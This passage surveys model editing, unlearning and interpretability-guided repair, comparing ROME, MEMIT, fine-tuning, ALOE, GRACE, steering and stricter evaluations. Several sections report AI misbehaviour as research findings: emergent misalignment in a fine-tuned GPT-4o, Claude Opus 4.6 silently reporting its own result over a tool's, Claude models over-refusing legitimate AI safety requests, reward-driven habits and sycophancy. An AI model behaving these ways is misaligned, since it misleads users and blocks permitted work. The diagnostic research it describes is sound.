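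They first followed an existing method. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. They chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added a fixed vector to each one's output. The vector pointed from the head's average activation for false answers towards its average for true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful and worked far better than the same procedure at 16 random heads.

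But the procedure favours the chosen heads. Both the choice of heads and the added vectors come from the same activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe also gets a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Their edit changes the running sum after a layer as follows:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (a\cdot o)\sum_h W_h b_h$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and $W_h$ holds the weights that carry head $h$'s output into the running sum. Training sets $a$, which controls the strength of the edit, and $b_h$, which controls its direction. To restrict the edit to certain heads, they set $b_h$ to zero for all the others.

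With these better edits, editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the output weights of every head. Editing a random set of 16 often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough alone, none of which had an accurate probe.

The equation makes this result slightly less surprising. It restricts which heads the edit writes through, but $a$ can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit at a single random head can therefore depend on information from the other heads.

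### What a successful edit proves about location

Researchers often confirm a location by editing it and showing that the behaviour changes. How much this proves depends on how often an edit at a wrong location would also work. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

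Suppose exactly one of Alpaca's 1,024 heads encodes truthfulness and an edit there always works. Before any test, each head has about a 0.1 percent chance of being the one. If edits at wrong heads work 5 times in 24, a successful edit multiplies a head's odds by 4.8, which raises its chance to only about 0.5 percent. For the sets of 16 heads, success is even weaker evidence because random sets succeeded so often.

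The same reasoning applies to ROME. A successful edit to Darrieux's mother tongue at layer 6 would be good evidence that layer 6 stores the fact if edits at other layers usually failed. But ROME works at nearly every layer, so success at layer 6 is almost no evidence. The edit still repairs the fault, but the claim that layer 6 stores the fact needs support from a separate test.

Tracing shows where activations carry information during a run, while an editor needs to know where changing the weights will alter the answer. Defenders of tracing can therefore reply that it was never meant to find the best layer to edit. Hase and colleagues accept this and don't reject the 2022 findings about how models recall facts. They also point out that tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and that ROME works better there than at other positions. So tracing may have helped researchers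 choose the position in the text, even though it did little to help them choose the layer.

Wang and Veitch found a similar exception on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. Edits at the heads with accurate probes did slightly better on these questions. Those heads may be somewhat connected to what the model represents as true, even if other heads can control its generated text just as well.

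### Looking up a fact and turning it into words

A more detailed explanation might identify a better place to edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) separates two stages of recall, similar to those Meng and colleagues proposed. In the first, lookup, MLP layers add facts about a person at the person's name. In the second, extraction, later components turn the relevant fact into a word. If an editor changes only extraction, the model might complete the Darrieux sentence with "English" while "French" remains in the running sum, where a differently worded question could still retrieve it.

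They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts from CounterFact and the sports that 1,567 athletes play. For the athletes, they trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and concluded that the model was looking up the sport in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probes, so they first found the components that directly affected the answer's score, then the MLP layers that affected it most through those components.

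They fine-tuned the lookup layers on the new answers and compared the result with fine-tuning the components found by causal tracing, random components, or the whole model. The located and random sets contained the same number of weights. Fine-tuning the traced components worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse, which agrees with the 2023 result. Edits to the lookup layers were more robust in several ways.

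One test asked for the athlete's sport in a multiple-choice format that the training hadn't used. When the researchers edited the facts for 16 or 64 athletes, lookup edits gave the new answer at least 40 percentage points more often than the other methods. On CounterFact, lookup edits also generalised best to rephrasings and had slightly fewer side effects on neighbouring facts.

The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport gives no information about another's, so recovering many of the other half's sports suggests that the edit had hidden the original facts without removing them. Up to 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits to traced components, compared with about 20 percent after lookup edits. After edits to traced components, probes could also still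 read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

This is the best evidence that understanding a mechanism can improve a repair, but the durability result comes from one narrow task. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing no matter which components the researchers had edited, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods. When they changed every basketball player's sport to golf, most methods performed about equally well, and retraining on half the players could simply teach the model to answer "basketball" for the rest.

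### Planting facts in known places

If an edit at a located site does no better than one at a random site, the location method may have chosen the wrong site. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by deciding in advance where a model would store new facts. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on questions about invented authors. For a tenth of the questions, training could change only a random tenth of the MLP neurons' output vectors. They then tried to make the models unlearn those facts, which means removing them without necessarily replacing them, by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

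Knowing the true location made no clear difference. With four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the others was nearly the same at both sites, and none of the differences was statistically significant. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) similarly found that, in image classifiers, changing a random set of weights removed a class of images about as well as changing the same number of weights that a standard method had marked as important.

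In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) added a test of durability. They planted the personal details of invented people in models of 1 and 7 billion weights, assigning each group of people its own randomly scattered 5 percent of the weights. They then checked whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. AlphaEdit scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. The test is harsh for AlphaEdit because the method changes whole matrices by formula and could hardly match weights scattered at random.

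They also built an "oracle" method that could change only the weights that held the target details. To test whether the details were gone, they trained each model on questions about other invented people and then asked repeatedly about the forgotten ones. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses but only tied with SimNPO, the best ordinary method, on phone and driving licence numbers. Its clearer benefit was milder side effects. In the larger model, the oracle lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by at most 1.5 percentage points, while SimNPO lowered them by 25 to 31.

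But the oracle also had a different training objective from SimNPO and could change far fewer weights. Boglioni and colleagues didn't repeat the oracle's training on a random set of weights of the same size, so they can't show how much of its advantage came from knowing the location. Lee and colleagues included that control, but their main experiments didn't test whether the facts returned after further training.

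Restricting changes to located parts has had a clearer benefit in work on broad capabilities. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security from three models of up to 8 billion weights. They located the relevant parts by swapping activations between hazardous questions and harmless ones on the same topic. In Qwen3-8B, their method cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 62.1 to 38.9 percent and kept 95.8 percent of the model's general performance. Training the whole model to forget gave similar accuracy on those questions but kept only 87.4 percent. This comparison doesn't show that the location mattered, since changing fewer weights might do less harm wherever they are. Changing 1 percent of the weights was enough to cut accuracy to 41.2 percent, while changing 5 percent cut it to 38.8 percent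 but did more harm to general performance. The knowledge came back more slowly under retraining, but enough retraining partly restored it.

A repair may have side effects even when the fault has been located correctly. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that the damage from removing unwanted knowledge also depends on how much structure it shares with knowledge the model should keep. If the same neurons help the model recall the mother tongues of Darrieux and Léon Blum, changing them to correct one could damage the other, however precisely they were located.

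### A test that would separate the explanations

A fairer experiment would make the same edits at four kinds of site: components that tracing ranks highly, components that a detailed account of the mechanism picks out, random components, and the best components found by trial. Every site should contain the same number of weights, and the edits should change those weights by about the same total amount, because larger changes tend to do more harm. The researchers should tune the editing method separately for each site, as Wang and Veitch did, so that a poor edit doesn't make a good site look bad. They should also choose the best site found by trial using one set of facts and test it on another, because its results on the first set will be partly due to luck.

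They would then compare only edits that give the new answer equally often, measuring how well each edit carries over to rephrased questions, what side effects it has, and whether it survives further training. If location doesn't matter, all four kinds of site should give similar results. If only a detailed mechanism helps, sites chosen from it should do better than both traced and random ones. If location matters mainly for durability, the differences should appear only after further training. If the best-found sites do clearly better than the rest, some property other than where the fact is stored must make a site easy to edit.

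Researchers have already done parts of this:

| Work | Sites compared | Rephrasing | Side effects | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Layers with strong and weak traces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and Veitch | Heads chosen by probes, random heads | No | Partly | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Lookup layers, traced components, random components | Yes | Yes | Yes, but informative on only one task |
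| Datta and colleagues | Traced, random and best-found layers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | True location, random location | No | Yes | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | True location, weights changed by other methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Das and Roy | Located parts, whole model | Adversarial prompts | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies compares located, random and best-found sites on all three outcomes. The easiest gap to fill is probably the one between the two planting experiments. Researchers could run the oracle method of Boglioni and colleagues on a random set of weights of the same size, then retrain both models. This would show whether knowing exactly where a fact is stored makes its removal last longer.

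## Repairing by retraining, added memory or steering

If an edit works in almost any layer, it may not be necessary to locate the fact first. The oldest alternative is to fine-tune the model on corrected examples. Researchers long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline for editing because it seemed to overfit each new fact and erase earlier ones.

### Fine-tuning in the right order

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute this poor record mostly to the order of training. Earlier editing studies trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list several times, and each update averages the gradients of a small batch of examples.

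The comparison of the two orders used 1,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, in five groups of 200. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned one fact at a time, it finally gave the new answer for 96 percent of the last group but only 51 percent of the first. When it instead made five passes through the whole list, it scored at least 97 percent on every group. The new order still badly damaged the model's general ability, lowering its average score on five standard tests from 57.3 percent to 39.3 percent. Averaging over larger batches recovered much of that loss.

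Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned 160 different parts of the model separately, five in each of its 32 layers. Nearly all of them gave almost perfect edit success, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for ROME. The choice mattered more for side effects. Early layers gave the best results on rephrased questions, while the MLP matrices of later layers did the least harm to general ability. They settled on a single MLP matrix in layer 22 and called the method LocFT-BF. These are the results after 3,000 CounterFact edits:

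| Method | Edit success | Rephrasings | General ability (57.3% before) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.1% | 0.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 39.9% | 54.1% | 10.6 |
| MEMIT | 71.9% | 48.5% | 19.3% | 9.3 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit have an advantage on CounterFact's rephrasings, which start with an irrelevant sentence, because both methods calculate their edits with random text in front of the question. When Yang and colleagues gave LocFT-BF the same kind of training text, it overtook both. On ZsRE, where the rephrasings are real paraphrases, LocFT-BF already led AlphaEdit by 75.8 to 40.6 percent. It also worked on a much larger scale, with Qwen2.5-72B giving the new answer 99.8 percent of the time after 100,000 edits. The model's general ability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5 percent.

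The comparison favours fine-tuning, which learned all 3,000 facts together while the other methods received them in sequence. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT still worked after 10,000 edits when it could also process them all at once. The time per edit is also an average over the whole list. Training on 3,000 facts takes about 19 minutes, and an editor who then finds one more error has to repeat the run with 3,001 facts or wait for more errors to accumulate.

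### Keeping the other answers in proportion

Yang and colleagues measured general ability but not locality. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) measured both in *KLOD*. After 3,000 CounterFact edits with LocFT-BF, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept its original answer on only 1.9 percent of unrelated prompts. Its general ability fell from 62.1 to 41.9 percent, although Yang and colleagues had seen almost no loss on the same five tests. The method may therefore be sensitive to details of the training.

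Jeong and colleagues trace the damage to the usual training objective. For the Darrieux sentence, it is

$$-\log p(\text{English}) = -z_{\text{English}} + \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

where $z_v$ is the score of word $v$. Training can reduce this quantity by raising the score of "English" or by lowering the scores of other words, in any proportion. It also keeps pushing after "English" is already the clear favourite.

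KLOD changes the objective in three ways. First, it stops pushing once "English" reaches a probability of 0.85, by using the loss

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

which is about 4.7 when $p$ is 0.05 and zero from 0.85 upwards. Second, it removes "English" from the list of possible next words, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and penalises any change in them from the original model. Third, it penalises any change in the model's predictions at earlier points in the sentence, such as after "The mother tongue of".

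An example with four possible words and invented probabilities shows what the second penalty does:

| Next word | Before the edit | Edit with no penalty | Edit with a large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.050 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| French | 0.760 | 0.120 | 0.010 |
| Italian | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| Dutch | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.090 |

Both edits give "English" the same probability. The first keeps the other three words in their original proportions, while the second makes "Dutch" the second most likely word for no reason.

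Jeong and colleagues compared the methods after 3,000 CounterFact edits:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: success | Rephrasings | Locality | Qwen2.5-7B: success | Rephrasings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 68.1% | 29.5% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 99.6% | 55.2% | 8.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

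KLOD is a large improvement, but more than half of the unrelated answers still changed on CounterFact, a hard test because its unrelated prompts concern close neighbours of the edited fact. On ZsRE, Llama's locality was 86.5 percent with KLOD, 51.2 percent with LocFT-BF and 36.1 percent with AlphaEdit. The comparison did not include MEMIT, and its scoring supplied the correct start of each answer, which raises every method's score.

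Keeping the old proportions leaves "French" as the second choice, so the old answer is the most likely to return if a rephrased question weakens the edit. This might explain why KLOD did worse than LocFT-BF on rephrased questions with Llama, though it did better with Qwen.

### Learned editors and added memories

MEND (2022) trains a second network to edit the model. This editor network learns from example edits, rephrasings whose answers should change, and unrelated questions whose answers should not. For each new fact, it converts the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use into a better weight change. This is fast, but the editor was trained on the original model, and every edit moves the weights further from the original. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, made 839 CounterFact edits to each of two Llama models with MEND, and the models gave almost none of the new answers. A later learned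 editor, RLEdit, accounts for earlier weight changes. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it reached 65.3 percent edit success on Llama-3-8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits, but general ability declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

An added memory handles matching questions without changing the model's original weights. GRACE keeps a list of entries beside the model, each with a stored activation, a radius and a replacement value. If the activation at a chosen layer falls within an entry's radius, GRACE substitutes that entry's value. WISE copies part of an MLP layer, writes the edits into the copy, and uses a router to send each question to either the original or the copy.

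GRACE and WISE both depend on recognising which questions an edit covers. GRACE misses rephrasings if its radius is small, and would answer "English" for Léon Blum if the radius is large. On Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that GRACE gave the new answer to about 98 percent of the edited questions and preserved at least 97 percent of unrelated answers, but got fewer than 9 percent of rephrasings right. Yang and colleagues found that WISE struggled even with the edited questions, succeeding on between 4 and 38 percent of them after 3,000 edits, depending on the model and dataset.

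### ALOE: learning when an edit applies

Li and colleagues divide an edit into a write, which carries the new fact, and an address, which determines when the write applies. ROME's formula contains both, but nobody trains the address, and every question that names Darrieux triggers the edit to some extent. ALOE learns an address from the whole question and builds it into one MLP layer:

$$F(h) = Wh + \sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i, \qquad g_i(h) = \phi\big(\alpha_i(v_i\cdot \bar h - \tau_i)\big)$$

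Here $h$ is the layer's list of neuron activations and $\bar h$ is the same list scaled to length 1. Edit $i$ has an address $v_i$, a write $u_i$ and a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1. The function $\phi$ is an S-shaped curve that drops to exactly zero at the low end, so an edit has no effect when its gate is closed.

To learn the address for Darrieux's mother tongue, ALOE needs a rephrasing that should open the gate and prompts that shouldn't, including an unrelated one and some about other facts of her life, such as "Danielle Darrieux was born in". It then adjusts the address using activations recorded while the model writes its own text, because these differ from those on prepared prompts. Next, it sets each gate's threshold $\tau_i$ and steepness $\alpha_i$. Finally, it calculates all the writes together, since several gates may open on the same question.

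Across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three datasets, edit success was between 95.5 and 99.9 percent and locality between 98.1 and 100 percent, after 839 to 1,301 edits. The older methods were much less consistent:

- *AlphaEdit* had edit success of at least 98 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, but locality between 33 and 58 percent.
- *MEMIT* had edit success of 16 percent or less on Llama-2-7B, but between 85 and 95 percent on Qwen3-8B.
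- *ROME* had edit success of about 98 percent on Qwen3-8B, but locality of 20 percent or less.

ALOE did poorly on rephrased questions, answering only 22 to 47 percent correctly. AlphaEdit answered 80 to 90 percent of them correctly on Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, ALOE's gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original questions but only 0.06 for rephrasings.

The way ALOE sets the gates partly explains this. Suppose that every prompt that should trigger an edit scores at least 0.6 against its address, and every prompt that shouldn't scores at most 0.2. ALOE sets the gate to 0.9 at a score of 0.6 and to zero at 0.2. A new rephrasing that scores 0.4 then opens the gate to only about 0.09. Lowering the threshold would open the gate for more rephrasings, but also for more questions about Darrieux's birthplace.

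Storage also grows with every edit. In a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each edit adds 18,432 numbers, so 10,000 edits would add about three times as many numbers as the matrix they correct contains.

### Retrieved text and steering

An editor can also leave the model unchanged and put the correct fact in the prompt. A search program finds a passage about Darrieux in a database of corrections and inserts it before the question. The passage can include its source, which most editing algorithms cannot use. But the search may find nothing if the question refers to Darrieux only as the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de…*.

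The model may also ignore the information it is given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It was right in this case, but the same tendency to override supplied information could lead a model to answer "French" after reading a passage that says "English".

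Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. It is better suited to changing broad tendencies than single facts, because a vector that pushes the model towards "English" would do so for Blum as well as for Darrieux. An editor could add the vector only when the question is about Darrieux, but that would be an added memory much like GRACE.

Strong steering also disrupts the model's writing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that when Anthropic steered every layer, the strongest push that avoided odd output was about a tenth of the typical activation's length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the same model at a single point to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The change worked about half the time, but some of the successful lines were strange, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

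These methods also differ in practical ways:

| Repair | What the editor needs | Cost | How to undo it | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service | A training run for the whole list, then nothing extra per answer | Restore the old weights, or retrain without the unwanted example | Many corrections that can wait for a scheduled update |
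| Learned editor | The weights and a set of example edits | Training an editor for each model, then a short calculation per edit | Restore the old weights | A few urgent corrections |
| GRACE or WISE | Control of the software that runs the model | Extra storage and a check on every question | Delete the entry in GRACE, or the side copy in WISE | Questions that recur in nearly the same words |
| ALOE | The weights, plus prompts inside and outside each edit's scope | Building the addresses, and storage for each edit | Set that edit's write to zero | Cases where side effects matter more than rephrasings |
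| Retrieved text | Only the prompt | A search and a longer prompt for every question | Delete the passage | Private models, and facts that change often |
| Steering | Access to activations while the model runs | One addition per token in each steered layer | Stop adding the vector | Broad tendencies, especially as a temporary measure |

### Tracing broad misbehaviour to a few features

Developers of very large models have also used internal explanations to diagnose faults that they then repaired by other means. The best-documented case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave much more widely. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested several ideas to a user who needed money quickly, including robbing a bank.

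In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's activity on a set of test prompts before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these to see which changed its behaviour.

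Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful was one that Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned many characters from its original training text, and that playing a malicious one made the bad examples easier to predict, so training strengthened that character and it then appeared on other topics.

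The repair was much simpler than the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, though this model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour remained slightly above normal even after longer training.

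This retraining did not use the features, and anyone who knew that the model had learned from bad examples could have tried good ones. But the explanation helped make sense of why correct health advice could repair damage from training on bad code, since correct examples of either kind might weaken the same persona. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from OpenAI, reports that features for a helpful assistant weaken during the bad training, and that they help cause good behaviour. Correct examples on any subject might restore these features, which would also fit the quick recovery.

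The features were more useful for detection. When 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although misalignment did not yet show in the behavioural tests. It appeared only at much higher shares of bad examples, 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. A developer watching this feature could have stopped the training before the model needed repair. However, Wang and colleagues first had to study models that already misbehaved to learn which feature to watch.

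Their method also needs a version of the model from before the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, removed this requirement by comparing good and bad answers that one model gave to the same prompts. They used gradients to estimate which features had made the bad answers more likely, then tested the top 100 by steering. They applied this to a model that gave harmful answers and to another that agreed too readily with users' beliefs. The same feature ranked first in both cases. Permanently suppressing it might reduce both faults, but it is also active on heated political argument, so the model might become worse at writing about politics. They tested the feature only by steering, so how well it would guide a lasting repair is unknown.

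### From internal evidence to training data

In Anthropic's clearest example of 2026, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the model represented that language long before switching to it.

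Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed from this that the model had learned to look for hints of a user's "real" native language. It could have learned this from training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples. The explanation showed the developers what to look for, which would have been hard to guess from the Russian reply alone. The obvious repair is to translate those answers or remove the examples, which doesn't require knowing which neurons represent Russian.

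An explanation can also help developers choose between repairs. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of the tool's 492, features related to deception were active, which suggested that the model was deliberately misleading the user. An attribution graph supported a more innocent explanation. The model had computed 491 while reading the question, and its answer relied more on that result than on the tool's. If deception were the cause, a developer might add training on honesty, but the graph supports training the model to report what its tools return. The innocent explanation is incomplete, though, because deception features also became active just after the model answered. Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy afterwards.

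In another case, the internal evidence mostly confirmed what Anthropic already suspected. Its Claude 4.5 models refused around 60 percent of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 refused 14 percent. The refusals seemed to come from wording that often appears in attempts at misuse, such as long explanations of why a request is legitimate. Features for harmful and deceptive requests became active while Opus 4.6 was still reading one such request, which suggests that it misclassified the request as harmful. But this analysis examined a refusal by Opus 4.6, so it helps explain the remaining refusals more than the drop in the refusal rate.

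Developers can sometimes find the cause of a fault from outside the model, without access to its activations. OpenAI's models, for example, began mentioning goblins and other creatures far too often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest, and a count like this shows where to look. The cause was a reward signal that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures, and further training spread the habit beyond that personality.

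OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes the repair. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered training data that contained creature words. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. For that model, OpenAI instead added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool Codex that began "Never talk about goblins".

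## Testing whether a repair worked

OpenAI could check its goblin repairs by counting mentions of goblins in later models' replies, without examining the models' activations. Some writers on regulation want to judge AI models in general this way, by their results rather than by explanations of how they work.

Michael Hsu argues in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* that regulators should ask only that a bank can see enough to find and correct a failure. Hsu was acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, from 2021 to 2025. When a bank's conventional risk model fails, staff can trace the failure to one part and fix it. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, a comment piece on Risk.net, gives the example of a stale series of market data. Hsu argues that explanations earn trust because they tell people what to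 fix, which explanations of language models can't yet do.

Hsu's main example is a money-laundering investigation. Hsu would split the job of deciding whether a transaction is suspicious into ten prompts that summarise the transaction, check it against a list of warning signs, score the risk and so on. Bank staff can check each output, and if the final report is wrong, they can find the prompt that caused the error and rewrite it. Hsu admits that long chains of prompts can be brittle, that hidden instructions in the input can hijack them, and that a model's written reasoning may not match its actual computation.

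*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) makes the broader legal argument that regulators should rely more on validation, which means checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. On this view, a medical tool with well-tested diagnoses deserves trust even if nobody can explain them. A bad explanation can do harm, because it may lead people to accept wrong advice without checking it. The paper proposes testing before and after release, partly by independent bodies, but adds that validation must not become an excuse for opacity where an explanation is practical.

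Research on model editing supports much of this. Causal tracing poorly predicted which layer was best to edit, and training on about 120 examples of secure code repaired a misaligned GPT-4o without using its features. But validation depends on good tests, and for several years the usual tests of model editing gave nearly every method an almost perfect score.

### Giving the model the answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic test called QAEdit. It has 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, one of which consists of real Google searches. For each of the 12,715 questions that Llama-2-7b-chat got wrong, they edited a fresh copy of the model to correct the answer, then asked the question again in the ordinary way. Across six editing methods, the edited models answered correctly 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared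 with about 96 percent in earlier tests. A version of fine-tuning did best, at 61.1 percent, followed by ROME at 58.5 percent, while GRACE scored 1.2 percent.

When Yang and colleagues kept the old datasets and changed only how they tested the models, average success across three models fell from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact and from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on ZsRE. This suggests that the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

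The usual test gives the model the correct preceding words each time it predicts the next one, a technique called teacher forcing. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name is one token. An edited model that would begin with "Albert" gets the first token wrong. The test then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" easy to predict, and then "Wilhelm Conrad", which does the same for "Röntgen". The model scores two thirds, although by itself it would have answered "Albert Einstein". Teacher forcing is a sensible way to train a model, but users can't supply the correct answer when they ask a question.

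The usual test also cuts the reply off at the length of the right answer, which hides whatever the model would have written next. Yang and colleagues found edited models that repeated Röntgen's name over and over, or gave the right answer and then contradicted it. "English" is probably a single token, so teacher forcing makes no difference when testing the Darrieux edit, but cutting the reply after one token would hide the rest of an answer such as "English, although she grew up speaking only French".

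To measure each effect, Yang and colleagues varied the test on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. In this table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Put "Please answer the question" in front | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
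| Have a judge model mark the answer, instead of counting matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Let the reply run until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

GRACE's score fell by more than half when four extra words were added, presumably because they moved the activation outside the stored radius. For fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and WISE, the largest drop came when the model was allowed to continue its reply.

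The standard in that last row is strict. The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong, so a model that names the right person five times fails. This standard probably suits a company that wants to put the model in front of customers, but a researcher who wants to know whether the edit added the fact may find it too strict. The 38.5 percent is better read as the share of usable answers, and the edits may have changed the model's answer more often than that.

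Developers also need to correct errors as they find them. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, average success fell to 9.3 percent. Most of that came from fine-tuning, which averaged 40.5 percent. The other methods averaged less than 3 percent, partly because each edit disturbs the ones before it. GRACE left all the unrelated answers intact but produced only about 2 percent of the new ones. In a further test on Llama-3-8b alone, MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method reached 30 percent success at any batch size.

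### Adding the word "not"

A model can pass an ordinary question-answering test and still have learned very little. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to a model in batches of 100, then asked each edited question again with "not" in it. They counted how often the model printed exactly the new answer, which is right for the original question and wrong for the negated one. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

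| Dataset | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and similar | The same with "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

Liu and colleagues think that the edits often create a shortcut from the name to the new word that depends little on the words in between. They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to a photograph makes a classifier call a panda a gibbon. They also tried the reverse, editing the model with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English." When they then asked the ordinary CounterFact questions, the model gave the negated answer 81.5 percent of the time.

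The design of ROME and MEMIT makes both results likely. Their edits act at the end of the name, before the model has reached "not", so only later layers can respond differently to the two sentences. In the reverse experiment, the editing procedure searches for a value that makes the model print "English" after "is not", but nothing in the procedure makes the model deny that she spoke English. An explanation of the method can therefore help even someone who judges only by results to choose which tests to run.

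But a high score on negated questions counts against an edit only if the same model handles "not" better for facts it learned in training. Liu and colleagues did not report how the unedited models did. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight unedited models on negated versions of questions they had answered correctly. For example, a model might still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its original answer in 71.1 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7 percent.

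So the edited Llama's 69.4 percent is close to the rate at which a slightly newer version repeats unedited answers. The comparison is rough, since the questions and prompts differ, but it considerably weakens the evidence from CounterFact. The edited fact may behave much like any other fact in a model that is bad at negation.

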